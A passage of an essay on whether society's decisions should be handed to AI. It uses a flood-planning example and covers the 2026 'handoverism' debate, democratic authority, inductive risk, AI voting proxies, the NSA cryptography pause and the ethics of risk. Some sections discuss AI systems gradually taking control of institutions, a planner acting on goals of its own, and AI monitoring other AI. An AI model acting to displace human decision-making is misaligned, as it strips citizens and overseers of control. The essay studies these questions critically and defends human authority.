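The argument's problems begin at step five. Safety statistics can be used to compare the car with the driver because both have the task of taking a passenger where she wants to go. She chose the destination, and nobody thinks the car should choose it for her because it brakes faster. Governing includes choosing the destination, such as whether the city should build the high wall or the lower one, and even a perfect safety record is not evidence that a planner would make that choice well.

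The argument therefore needs another premise to get from driving to governing. One possibility is that people have already agreed on the goals of government and only need them carried out. That is true of some matters, and the argument works for those. But if people set the goals and can change them, they have delegated the work while still directing society. The other possibility is that there are correct goals for a society, that the machine knows them better than people do, and that getting them right matters more than having people choose them. This would justify a handover, but it is a large ethical claim, and no amount of evidence about cars, cancer drugs or floods bears on whether getting the goals right matters more than having people choose them.

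The statistical evidence for safety is also weaker for governing than for driving, because there are far fewer trials. If cars make a million trips without a fatal crash, and the trips are independent and equally dangerous, we can be 95 percent confident that the chance of a fatal crash on each trip is below about 3 in a million. If a machine governs a city for twenty years without a disaster, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 14 percent on the yearly chance of disaster. Supporters could narrow this gap by trying the machine in hundreds of cities, but cities running the same software might all fail together. More trials would still measure only how well the machine avoided outcomes that everyone counts as disasters.

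Supporters of machine rule can also argue, with some force, that voters don't really choose the government's goals now. They choose between two or three candidates, who then pursue other goals. A machine that asked every resident what she wanted and took the answers seriously might follow the public's goals more faithfully than a council does. That could well be true, and it would be a reason to use such a machine. But this reason depends on the machine following residents' answers, so it would no longer apply once the machine began to act on goals of its own.

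### Who said what in the autumn of 2026

By November 2026 handoverism had become a public controversy, and a good deal of the argument was about who actually believed in it.

In a lecture at Harvard in October, Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, called this outlook a "silent consensus" among the people who build AI. They take it for granted, he said, that machines will end up running society in place of humans. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the industry "share the intuition that it is inevitable", though they don't agree that it is good. He said that he despised the consensus. In November, OpenAI published an adapted version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), in which Ball notes that the views are his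 own and not necessarily the company's.

Ball's consensus is a prediction, whereas Alexander's handoverism is a view about what would be good for people. Someone can hold either without the other, but much of the later reporting mixed them up.

Teslo published her essay three weeks after moving to San Francisco. It opens with an employee of a large AI company telling her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome". He saw no other option once superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) arrived, and he thought it much better than everybody dying. Other people she met regarded the same future as one of the good ones. Teslo objects that even in the happy version, humanity lives comfortably but no longer decides the direction of its civilisation. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity is supposed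 to have consented.

According to Parekh, she also estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds "some version" of this view, with a higher share among people in core roles inside them. Parekh's account of her range of views includes people who are merely resigned, but Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites the same figure as the share that *supports* handover. The figure is one newcomer's estimate, not a survey result.

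The Axios report appeared on November 25, a week after Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Mills cited unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company, and wrote that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that Amodei had often argued in public for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

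Mills also collected remarks that Amodei made under his own name. In February he told *The New York Times* that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The same month he said on CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to human scientists, and had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But Mills also quotes him as saying that there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even where people make worse decisions, which is very close to Raz's independence condition.

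Amodei replied on the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared rule by AI with autocracy, which he said would also be a mistake even if it made decisions more efficiently. He directly rejects the last step of the car argument, and his stated objection applies even if the machine governs well.

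Amodei then distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it carry out a particular task from beginning to end. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that his examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He thought automation was clearly desirable in many such cases and would save many lives, but that it might make sense to slow or stop some of it to protect jobs or to keep AI from building more powerful AI on its own. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), in *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), adds that he thought people might want to do some things themselves, even where AI does them better, to keep their understanding and control of what matters.

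Amodei's denial only partly answers the Axios report. The headline referred to surrendering free will, but the text described a view that humanity should give up "some decision-making power", which critics called a slippery slope to losing free will. Amodei rejected both the stronger phrase and government by AI. His denial covers his own opinions, but it can't establish what some of his employees believe. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks on the subject, and an Axios spokesperson told Castro that the outlet stood by its reporting.

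Williams doesn't believe the denial. He defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should give control to an all-powerful AI with the final say over the future of the species. He thinks readers can reasonably infer Amodei's support for this from his writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have expressed theirs much more explicitly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees, writing in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that the denial matches everything he knows of Amodei's public statements. The closest he found to a counterexample was a slide from a 2023 company presentation, which he doubted had gone through full corporate approval.

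Mowshowitz seems to have the stronger argument about the remarks that Mills collected. Driving, research and even weapons are tasks in Amodei's sense, however alarming the last one is, and a person can want machines to do all three under an elected government. The passage about distributing resources is the hardest to classify as describing a task, but Amodei offered it as one possible future. His colleagues' remarks are better evidence about the company than about him.

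Earlier in November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be okay with one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called government by AI a "terrible idea", according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*. He accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. If he is right about the products, the leaders of these companies all reject a handover while building the systems that would make one possible.

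The journalist Garrison Lovely thought the real difficulty with Amodei's position was that Amodei had decided for everyone else whether to build such a technology at all. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin with that decision. Even a company that sincerely opposes rule by AI can therefore leave the public with very little to decide.

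### Whether anyone could refuse

Ball's silent consensus can rest on the inevitability of machine rule, without any argument that it would be good. If machines will rule whatever anyone wants, the only useful question is which ones, and a careful handover to an aligned system is better than an accidental one to something worse. The man Teslo met held roughly this position.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) regard government by machines as a catastrophe, but their paper *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the most developed account of why it might be unavoidable. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. A state that depends on its citizens' work and taxes, for example, has to keep them reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. If machines become the more competitive choice for most roles, including making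 decisions, firms and governments will come under pressure to use fewer people, and those that resist will lose out to those that don't. Voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from replacing people will have more money to influence the law and public opinion. Machines could therefore come to govern without seizing power and without anyone deciding to hand it over.

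In the flood city, it might begin with the council keeping control of its budget while neighbouring cities give theirs to a planner. The neighbours' taxes fall and their repairs get done sooner. Businesses move there, and after a few years the council has less money and a harder time explaining to residents why it insists on governing. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as roon, who thinks something like this has already happened to organisations. He says that whatever their original goal, they converge on speeding up the machine future and giving more of themselves to it.

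Ball answers that people who expected this have been wrong about how fast it would happen. He told his Harvard audience that if these people had heard a description of today's AI systems five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more joblessness than there is. That is a fair point against anyone who thinks the end is months away, but a weaker one against Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a process that is gradual by definition and could look much like this in its early years. Ball conceded that he might be mistaken, and that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human ones, many founding ideas of liberalism "may well have to go out the window".

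AI companies might be able to stop together, or governments might be able to stop them, even though each company may be right that stopping alone would achieve nothing because its rivals would carry on. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Teslo says that some of the builders want an external force to stop them because they feel they can't do it on their own. They are describing a failure to coordinate, which is a serious obstacle, but one that laws and treaties have sometimes overcome. Kulveit and colleagues evidently think the outcome is open, since they call for research and governance to prevent it. Believing that the outcome is inevitable could also help bring it about, if the people best placed to object decide that there is no point.

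Even a correct prediction would not give the planner a right to rule. If the council could not stop the planner from taking over, residents might be wise to prefer a kind planner to a cruel one. People under occupation may likewise prefer one general to another, but their preference doesn't give that general any authority.

Mowshowitz, who opposes handover, raises a more practical challenge. He says every alternative he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last. He thinks most AI companies know the public doesn't want a handover but have nothing better, and they talk about doing something democratic in the hope that somebody will work it out later, perhaps with help from wiser AI. He calls this "The Plan is No Plan".

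One of the alternatives Mowshowitz considers comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to keep control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. Barak says the present path won't achieve this. The plan would need a cap on the rate of AI progress, and Mowshowitz notes that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or implement one.

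Mowshowitz reports that he knows of no stable alternative, though he hasn't proved that none exists. But the burden he puts on defenders of human control is reasonable. Showing that people have the right to govern isn't enough if the proposed arrangement would last only until some competitor abandoned it. The same test applies to handover, which is stable in a desirable way only if the AI is aligned and stays aligned, and which may be very hard to correct if it isn't. The test also applies to the one plan Mowshowitz considers less doomed, not building superintelligent AI in the first place, because every capable company and country would have to hold back, including those that expected to win.

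## Choosing which tasks to pursue

However people and machines share power, someone has to decide what the machines work on. Machines may excel at many projects, but there will not be enough money, computing power and time to pursue them all at once.

### Being good at a task is no reason to do it first

Suppose the flood planner has become as good at housing as it is at hydrology, and the council asks what this year's building budget would buy. The planner correctly reports that the money could pay for either the lower wall or permanent homes for 300 families who now live in shelters. The council now knows what it must give up to get either one. But a resident who would choose the wall and a resident who would choose the homes can both accept these estimates, so the estimates can't settle their disagreement.

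Skill helps with some choices between goals, because much of what people call a goal is a means to something else. The council presumably wants a wall because it wants dry houses, and if the planner shows that pumps would keep them dry for less money, the council should drop the wall. The planner can also show that a goal is impossible, or that two goals conflict when everyone had assumed they were compatible. The council still has to decide how much it cares about dry houses compared with homes for people who have none. There may be a right answer to that too, and a machine might even find it, but the residents have no measurement to check it against.

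A machine's skill at a task is one reason to put that task first, because money goes further where machines do well, but it isn't enough to settle the order. If the planner could halve flood damage but barely improve the schools, a dollar spent on floods would achieve more of its purpose. That doesn't show that reducing flood damage is worth more than improving schools. The planner might also be able to double the number of tulips in the parks for the price of one library, and people could still reasonably prefer the library.

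### Citizens choose aims, experts choose means

Thomas Christiano, who defended equal votes as a public sign of equal standing, also proposed a way to combine them with expertise. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), he argues that citizens should choose the aims of their society, including how to trade one aim against another when they can't have both, while legislators, officials and experts work out the means. Citizens can then judge what matters without learning hydrology or tax law, which few have time to do. Their interests also differ most over what matters, and a lower status in deciding it would hurt them most.

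This arrangement suits very capable machines because, as the planner gets better at choosing means, residents can leave more of the work to it without giving up any say over the aims. But the aims have to be fairly specific. If residents ask the planner to "keep the city safe", it will have to choose between Harbourside and Lowfield. They can avoid this by asking it to "bring the yearly chance of a flood down to 1 in 200 in every district". Residents will also have to revise their aims as the work goes on. If the cheapest route for the wall runs through a cemetery, they will discover that they care about the cemetery, which nobody had thought to list.

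They also need some way to tell whether the planner is pursuing their aims or different ones. Christiano addressed this problem for human experts in his later essay *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens* (2012). Part of his answer is that understanding overlaps. A policy adviser can follow much of what an economist says, a politician can follow the adviser, and an attentive voter can follow the politician. If a machine is far ahead of every engineer in the city, the engineers may be unable to follow it, even if advisers, politicians and voters can still follow one another.

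### How much evidence is enough

The main objection to Christiano's division is that nobody can choose means without making value judgments along the way. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Philosophers now call it the argument from inductive risk, the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from incomplete evidence. It goes roughly like this:

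1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is a value judgment.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their work.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. A sensible person would demand much stronger evidence that the drug was safe than that the buckles were sound, because a mistake about the drug could kill people, while a faulty buckle would only be an inconvenience.

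The flood city faces the same problem whenever a storm approaches. Suppose the planner gives a 15 percent chance that the river will flood tonight, and the city has to decide whether to order an evacuation. It can make two mistakes. Let C1 be the cost of a needless evacuation, C2 the cost of a missed flood, and p the probability of a flood. If the city evacuates, it makes a mistake only when no flood comes, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If everyone stays, the expected cost is p × C2. Evacuating is better when p × C2 is greater than (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to:

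p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

The right-hand side is the threshold that the forecast has to exceed. Two people who accept the same forecast can reach opposite decisions:

| | Costs of 1 and 9 | Costs of 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Expected cost of evacuating at 15 percent | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Expected cost of staying at 15 percent | 1.35 | 0.60 |
| Better decision | Evacuate | Stay |

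The two people might also agree about every other fact. Suppose an evacuation costs $4 million in lost wages and business. A flood would kill two people if everyone stayed and nobody if everyone left, and it would do the same damage to buildings either way. If the city would spend up to $20 million to save a life, the two deaths count as a $40 million loss. Subtracting the $4 million that the city saved by not evacuating makes C2 $36 million, nine times C1. If the city would spend only $10 million to save a life, C2 is $16 million, four times C1. The planner can improve the estimates of lost wages and deaths, and it could predict how many residents will ignore the next order after a false alarm. But it can't learn how much the city should spend to save a life from data about the river, however much it collects.

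Rudner's argument from inductive risk loses some force as forecasts improve. A perfect forecaster would announce only 0 or 100 percent, so every threshold in between would lead to the same order. Suppose that over 1,000 dangerous tides an old system gives 200 forecasts between 10 and 20 percent, and a better one gives only 20. The two people in the table would then disagree on 20 nights instead of 200, though they would disagree as much as before on those nights. The choice between the two walls, however, would remain even if the forecasts were perfect. A defender of public choice should therefore not rest the whole case on inductive risk.

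In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let somebody else decide what to do. On this view the planner reports 15 percent, the council sets the threshold, and Christiano's division holds. Rudner had foreseen this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the evidence supports that number.

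In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas describes a case in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers, from a study of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer, and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who is unsure about a slide still has to classify it, and a habit of calling doubtful slides cancerous will make dioxin look more dangerous. The pathologist is therefore choosing which mistake to risk, long before any official sees a probability.

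The planner's forecast contains choices like this too. Perhaps one tide gauge has been giving odd readings, and the forecast chance of a flood is 15 percent with the gauge and 8 percent without it. If the city evacuates at 10 percent, whoever decides whether to trust the gauge also decides whether people leave their homes. The planner's developers may also have trained it to treat a missed flood as worse than a false alarm. Its 15 percent might then already include a safety margin, and a council that set a low threshold to avoid missed floods would be adding a second one.

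The council can vote on the ratio of C1 to C2, the largest value judgment in the decision, even though it can't vote on every gauge. It can also insist on forecasts without a hidden safety margin, and on being told about any doubtful choice that would have changed the order. Courts need similar rules when judges use risk scores to decide whom to detain. The planner and its engineers will still make smaller value judgments, so Rudner is right that nobody can separate aims from means completely. But that doesn't justify leaving the large judgments to the planner. If anything, it gives the council a reason to look for value judgments in choices that seem purely technical.

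### Predicting a choice and authorising it

Supporters of machine rule can reply that the missing costs are just more facts to learn. A machine could read what residents have written, ask each of them a few questions, and predict their answers to thousands more. It would then know, perhaps better than they do, how much they care about lost wages, deaths and cemeteries, and could choose on their behalf.

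Researchers have begun to build parts of this. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviews projects that use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to summarise public opinion, find compromises or stand in for voters. In one project, Generative Social Choice, GPT-4 wrote statements to represent participants' opinions on abortion policy and predicted which ones each person would support. Afterwards, 84 percent of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Another team trained models on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to predict individuals' political preferences, so that the models could eventually take part in decisions on their behalf.

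Lazar and Manuali surveyed this research in mid-2024 and thought that models could not yet track a person's judgments reliably. Models have improved a great deal since then, but most of the argument against using them this way doesn't depend on their mistakes. Authorising a choice is an act, and even a correct prediction of what someone would choose doesn't replace it. If a polling company could predict every election perfectly, the country would still hold elections, because a prediction that a candidate will win doesn't give her the office. Similarly, Slater's employer had not authorised the furniture, even if he would have chosen it himself.

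Perfect predictions would not tell the city how to combine its residents' wishes either. Suppose all the residents want whichever wall protects their own district better. If the city counted each resident equally, the lower wall would win by 20,000 to 5,000. But compared with the lower wall, the high wall would reduce average annual damage in Harbourside by $8 million and increase it in Lowfield by $3 million. If the city went by how much each district would pay for the wall it prefers, the high wall would win. The planner could know everyone's preferences exactly and would still have to choose between counting people and counting money, which is much the same choice as before.

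The reply is more persuasive if residents agree to it first. A busy tenant might appoint an AI proxy to vote for her on small matters, read a monthly list of its votes, and overrule or dismiss it whenever she likes. She would then have authorised its votes. Lazar and Manuali grant that such proxies could be more faithful than politicians and think the experiment is worth running, but they have several objections.

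One objection is that people who lose a decision need a reason to accept it. A majority vote gives them one, because everyone can understand the rule and check the count. When a language model writes a compromise and judges how much support it has, nobody can inspect the rule it used, and a second run might produce a different answer. This objection seems right about models that merge everyone's opinions into a single result. It is weaker against proxies, since the city could count their votes as openly as human ones and each resident could check her own proxy's vote.

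Counting the votes openly would not help if the proxies shared a bias their owners didn't notice. Suppose 13,000 residents support the lower wall and 12,000 support the high one, and the proxies vote as their owners would 95 percent of the time. If the proxies make mistakes at the same rate on both sides, the lower wall still wins, by 12,950 votes to 12,050. If all 1,250 mistakes favour the high wall, it wins by 13,250 to 11,750, though a developer could report 95 percent accuracy in both cases. Lazar and Manuali also question whether AI proxies would think in as many different ways as the people they represent.

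Another objection is that proxies treat people's preferences as fixed. A Harbourside owner who has to meet a Lowfield tenant may change his mind about the wall, and Lazar and Manuali think that changing one's mind in this way is valuable in itself and also leads to better-considered opinions. A better proxy might predict this change, but the owner would not have met the tenant or understood why she was afraid, and he would have less reason to accept a result he disliked. Most voters never have such a meeting either, so the objection also counts against ordinary elections, though elections at least allow for one.

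Lazar and Manuali conclude that language models should be kept well away from formal decisions and used to help with the public discussion that comes before them. A model could translate the council's proposals for residents who don't speak the language well, or help people navigate complicated government information. It could also summarise thousands of comments on the two walls, provided it didn't leave out a comment from a resident who had noticed something important.

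### When doubt about values supports a public say

People also disagree about which values developers should build into AI systems, and many writers think this is a reason to let the public decide. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines whether it is. The paper separates the technical problem of getting a system to follow a set of values from the problem of deciding what the values should be. Common training methods don't settle the second problem. Developers can train a model on people's ratings of its answers or on a written list of principles, but either experts or the public could supply these.

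If we knew for certain which values were correct, Steingrüber and Baum argue, we could justify imposing them by showing that they were correct. We don't know, because reasonable people disagree about values and even about whether such questions have right answers. This leaves what they call a justificatory gap. Supporters of democracy hope to fill it with a political justification, in which the values are acceptable because everyone affected had a say in them. (Estlund's acceptability requirement doesn't depend on this uncertainty, so his argument for a public say would survive without it.)

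Uncertainty alone doesn't show that the public should decide, because a person who doubts every answer might as well consult experts or toss a coin. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising argument is that a public say prevents illegitimate coercion. To make it work, a supporter has to show four things:

1. The values in an AI system can coerce the people who use it.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
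3. A democratic process could justify it.
4. Experts could not prevent or justify it in some other way.

Whether an AI assistant's values coerce its users depends on the alternatives. If an assistant refuses to buy meat, its owner can use another assistant or walk to the butcher, and nobody has coerced her. If everyone has to shop through that one assistant, then whoever chose its values has restricted what she can eat. Someone who objects to this coercion while being unsure about values in general has to be fairly sure that coercion is wrong. That position is awkward but consistent, since people can be surer of some values than of others.

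A problem with the third claim is that democratic procedures have built-in values, such as the equality of votes, that some of the people affected may also reject. The public might also agree on so little that its shared principles would hardly guide a machine. Somebody would then have to add other values, which would need their own justification.

One objection to the fourth claim is that experts could make sure people can always choose among several AI systems with different values. They could also use a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty, such as "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which weights each moral view by how likely it is to be correct and picks the option with the highest weighted score.

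Suppose the planner choosing between the two walls gives a 60 percent chance to the view that only the number of people flooded matters, and a 40 percent chance to the view that only damage matters. The lower wall spares 280 people a year from flooding but allows $5 million more damage. Under this rule, it is the better choice if sparing one person matters at least as much on the first view as preventing about $12,000 in damage does on the second. The rule is useful because it makes a vague dispute precise, but somebody still has to set the 60 percent and the rate of exchange between people and dollars, and residents will disagree about both.

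Doubt about values therefore gives the public a much stronger claim over the flood wall than over a shopping assistant. The city will build only one wall, so residents who dislike the planner's values can't switch to a competitor. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgment and public participation, at least for some uses, along with safeguards against any one AI system becoming the only option. If those safeguards fail and everyone comes to depend on a single system, people who dislike its values won't be able to switch either, and the public will have a stronger claim to a say in them.

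### Who may stop a line of research

In December 2026 a dispute broke out over whether AI companies should work on mathematics that could help to break encryption. Encryption protects bank payments and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the US government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on this mathematics. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps to protect American ones.

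*The New York Times* reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The request was already weeks old, and the agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Reuters then reported that Google had also paused and that Anthropic had been holding back since October (Geo News, 2026, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*). Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering permanent rules, which might require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first.

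All of this came from unnamed sources, who don't fully agree. VandeHei wasn't sure whether every company had paused. On December 8 the NSA responded that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The agency could sincerely believe that even if it had asked companies to put off one kind of research, so the response is weak evidence that it didn't.

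OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention a pause in their joint statement of December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). They said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the government, and had restricted access to the findings. They said the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public or affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. But they defended testing what their models could do, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to replace the system.

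They cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, who had objected a day earlier to slowing such research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she welcomed closer coordination with security agencies and agreed that researchers should be careful about how they disclose dangerous discoveries. But she opposed slowing the discoveries themselves, arguing that cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry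 clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported that other independent experts and large technology companies also argued that the controls would harm national security.

They object mainly to the means. If rivals will soon find the same weaknesses on their own, a pause delays defenders and gains them little. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The NSA's supporters can answer that spies could steal even an unfinished attack, but not research that nobody has done. Both sides are weighing the risk of a needless pause against the risk of a stolen discovery, and people with Goldwasser's knowledge are well placed to estimate how likely each one is.

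Whether the pause was wise is a separate question from who had the right to choose it, so someone can consistently think the decision was mistaken and still accept that the government was entitled to make it. Altman, of OpenAI, treated the two questions separately. His company had just endorsed Goldwasser's point that slowing research won't stop adversaries, but he told a podcast that the government was right to make the decision because encryption was a "huge national security issue".

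The companies certainly had the right to stop their own research, but their right to start it is less clear, because nearly everyone who uses a bank depends on the encryption they were learning to break. Somebody else was likely to look for the same weaknesses, and the companies reported what they found. That is a good defence of their choice, but it doesn't settle whether a few companies should have been choosing for everyone.

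The NSA has a better claim because it answers to an elected government. But its two aims can conflict, since protecting codes gives it reason to get a weakness fixed quickly and breaking codes gives it reason to keep the weakness secret and use it. A first look at every discovery would serve both aims, and somebody would then have to decide which took priority. On Christiano's division, that decision belongs to citizens and the people they elect, who could hardly make it while the arrangement was secret. VandeHei thought the government was acting sensibly, but he compared the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". Reuters could not find out whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them.

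The government has good reason to hide a method for breaking codes, but much less reason to hide the rules for stopping research, such as who may order a pause, on what grounds, and for how long. An attacker would learn nothing useful from those rules, and Congress could debate them openly without seeing the mathematics. That would give Americans a say over which aim comes first, but not people in other countries who rely on the same encryption.

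## Imposing risks on other people

Research into breaking encryption puts bank customers around the world at risk, and nobody asked them whether they would accept it. Ordinary life depends on people exposing one another to chances of harm, usually without asking. These risks range from plainly acceptable to plainly unacceptable.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge just as it begins to open and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree. But if the driver proposed a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10^30 chance of a fatal crash, Häggström wouldn't object, because he takes far bigger risks whenever he crosses a street. A theory of permissible risk has to explain why the two cases differ and help with the cases in between.

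### Adding up the harms and benefits

Expected-value reasoning multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. If each of the four people in the taxi has 40 years left to live, a 1 percent chance of a fatal crash shortens their lives by a combined 1.6 years on average, while the jump saves them a combined 20 minutes. For the safer manoeuvre, the average loss is much less than a billionth of a second. The method gives a sensible answer in both cases, counts everyone's life equally, and works for any risk that someone can quantify.

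It also lets small gains to many people outweigh the death of one. Suppose the flood city has a low road through Lowfield that it closes at high tide. Leaving it open would save each of the city's 25,000 residents three minutes a day, but about once a year the water would drown someone on foot. The residents would save a total of 52 years each year, and the person who drowned would lose perhaps 40 years of life. The sum favours leaving the road open, but most people would think the city shouldn't let someone drown every year to shorten everyone else's journey.

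A defender can count a lost year of life as worse than a year of scattered minutes, which seems right. But however much worse it is, a large enough city would save enough minutes to outweigh it. A better reply is that real cities make such trades. Any city could save lives by lowering its speed limit to a walking pace, but hardly anyone wants that, so a theory that implies closing the low road should not also imply banning cars.

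The method gives stranger results when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes enormous. Häggström calculates that a one in a million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. He gives this figure serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply a very small chance by a very large outcome. If the sum includes everyone who might ever live, on some estimates even a 1 in 10^30 chance comes to trillions of deaths, and the method would forbid actions as ordinary as crossing a street.

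### A right not to be endangered

The man on the low road could object that the city has no right to sacrifice his life. On a rights-based view, he has a right not to be killed for other people's convenience, however much time they would save in total. It seems natural to infer that he also has a right not to be endangered.

Robert Nozick, who defended strong individual rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), saw a problem with this step. He asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights has to be before imposing it stops being a violation. If every chance counts, nobody may drive to work, fly a plane over a house or light a stove in a block of flats. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, agrees that an unqualified right against risk would drastically restrict what people could do. But a theory based on rights can't treat risks to others as unimportant either, so Steigleder concludes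 that the right needs qualifying.

The obvious qualification is a cut-off, such as a right against any risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year. That would permit driving, but it would also permit a hundred factories to each expose the same neighbour to a risk just under that limit. Together they would give her a nearly 10 percent chance of dying within the year, though none would have violated her rights.

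Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses Nozick's problem to defend building advanced AI. He thinks people who object on principle to raising others' risk of death would have trouble avoiding hypocrisy, since they raise it themselves whenever they drive to work or pass on the flu. He is right that the possibility of killing someone isn't enough to rule out an action, but the size of the risk and the reasons for imposing it still matter. A short drive has well under a one in a million chance of killing anybody, and the pedestrians it endangers probably use cars or buses too.

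### What each person could reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a way to protect the man on the low road without giving him a veto over every car. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an action is right if we could justify it to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. This view, which he called contractualism, compares people's objections one at a time. The man who drowns loses his life, while the resident most harmed by closing the road loses three minutes a day. That resident's complaint is no stronger when 25,000 people share it, because no single person suffers the total loss.

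But nobody knows in advance who will drown, and contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's objections before or after the outcome is known. Suppose a disease will leave a million children with a permanent limp, and a vaccine would protect all of them but kill one. If we compare outcomes (the *ex post* version), the dead child has a far stronger objection than any child with a limp, so nobody may use the vaccine. If we compare prospects (the *ex ante* version), each child exchanges a certain limp for a one-in-a-million chance of death, which most parents would probably accept. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante version. This version takes account of numbers without adding up different people's losses, because a vaccine that killed a thousand of the children would give each child a thousand times the risk, and so a stronger objection.

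Both versions have awkward results, as Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. The ex ante version makes it matter whether anyone knows who the victim will be. Suppose a blood test could identify the child whom the vaccine would kill. Her parents could reject giving her the vaccine after the test, but not before it. A health service could keep the policy acceptable by not running the test, even though the same child would die.

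The philosopher Aaron James describes the choice as a dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). If contractualists look at outcomes, they can hardly justify the risks that most public policy creates, because almost every road or power station eventually kills somebody. If they look only at prospects, it isn't clear that their recommendations differ from those of cost-benefit analysis.

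The low road shows that there is at least some difference. If everyone both drives and walks along it, each resident saves about 18 hours a year and faces a 1 in 25,000 chance of losing 40 years, an average loss of about 14 hours. Every resident can expect to come out ahead, so an ex ante contractualist could leave the road open. But if the drivers all live in Harbourside and the walkers all live in Lowfield, the walkers face all the danger and save no time. They can reasonably reject the policy even though the city's total is unchanged. Suikkanen thinks contractualists should consider both the harms that actually happen and the risks people had to live under. That seems wise, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each.

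### Sharing risks on fair terms

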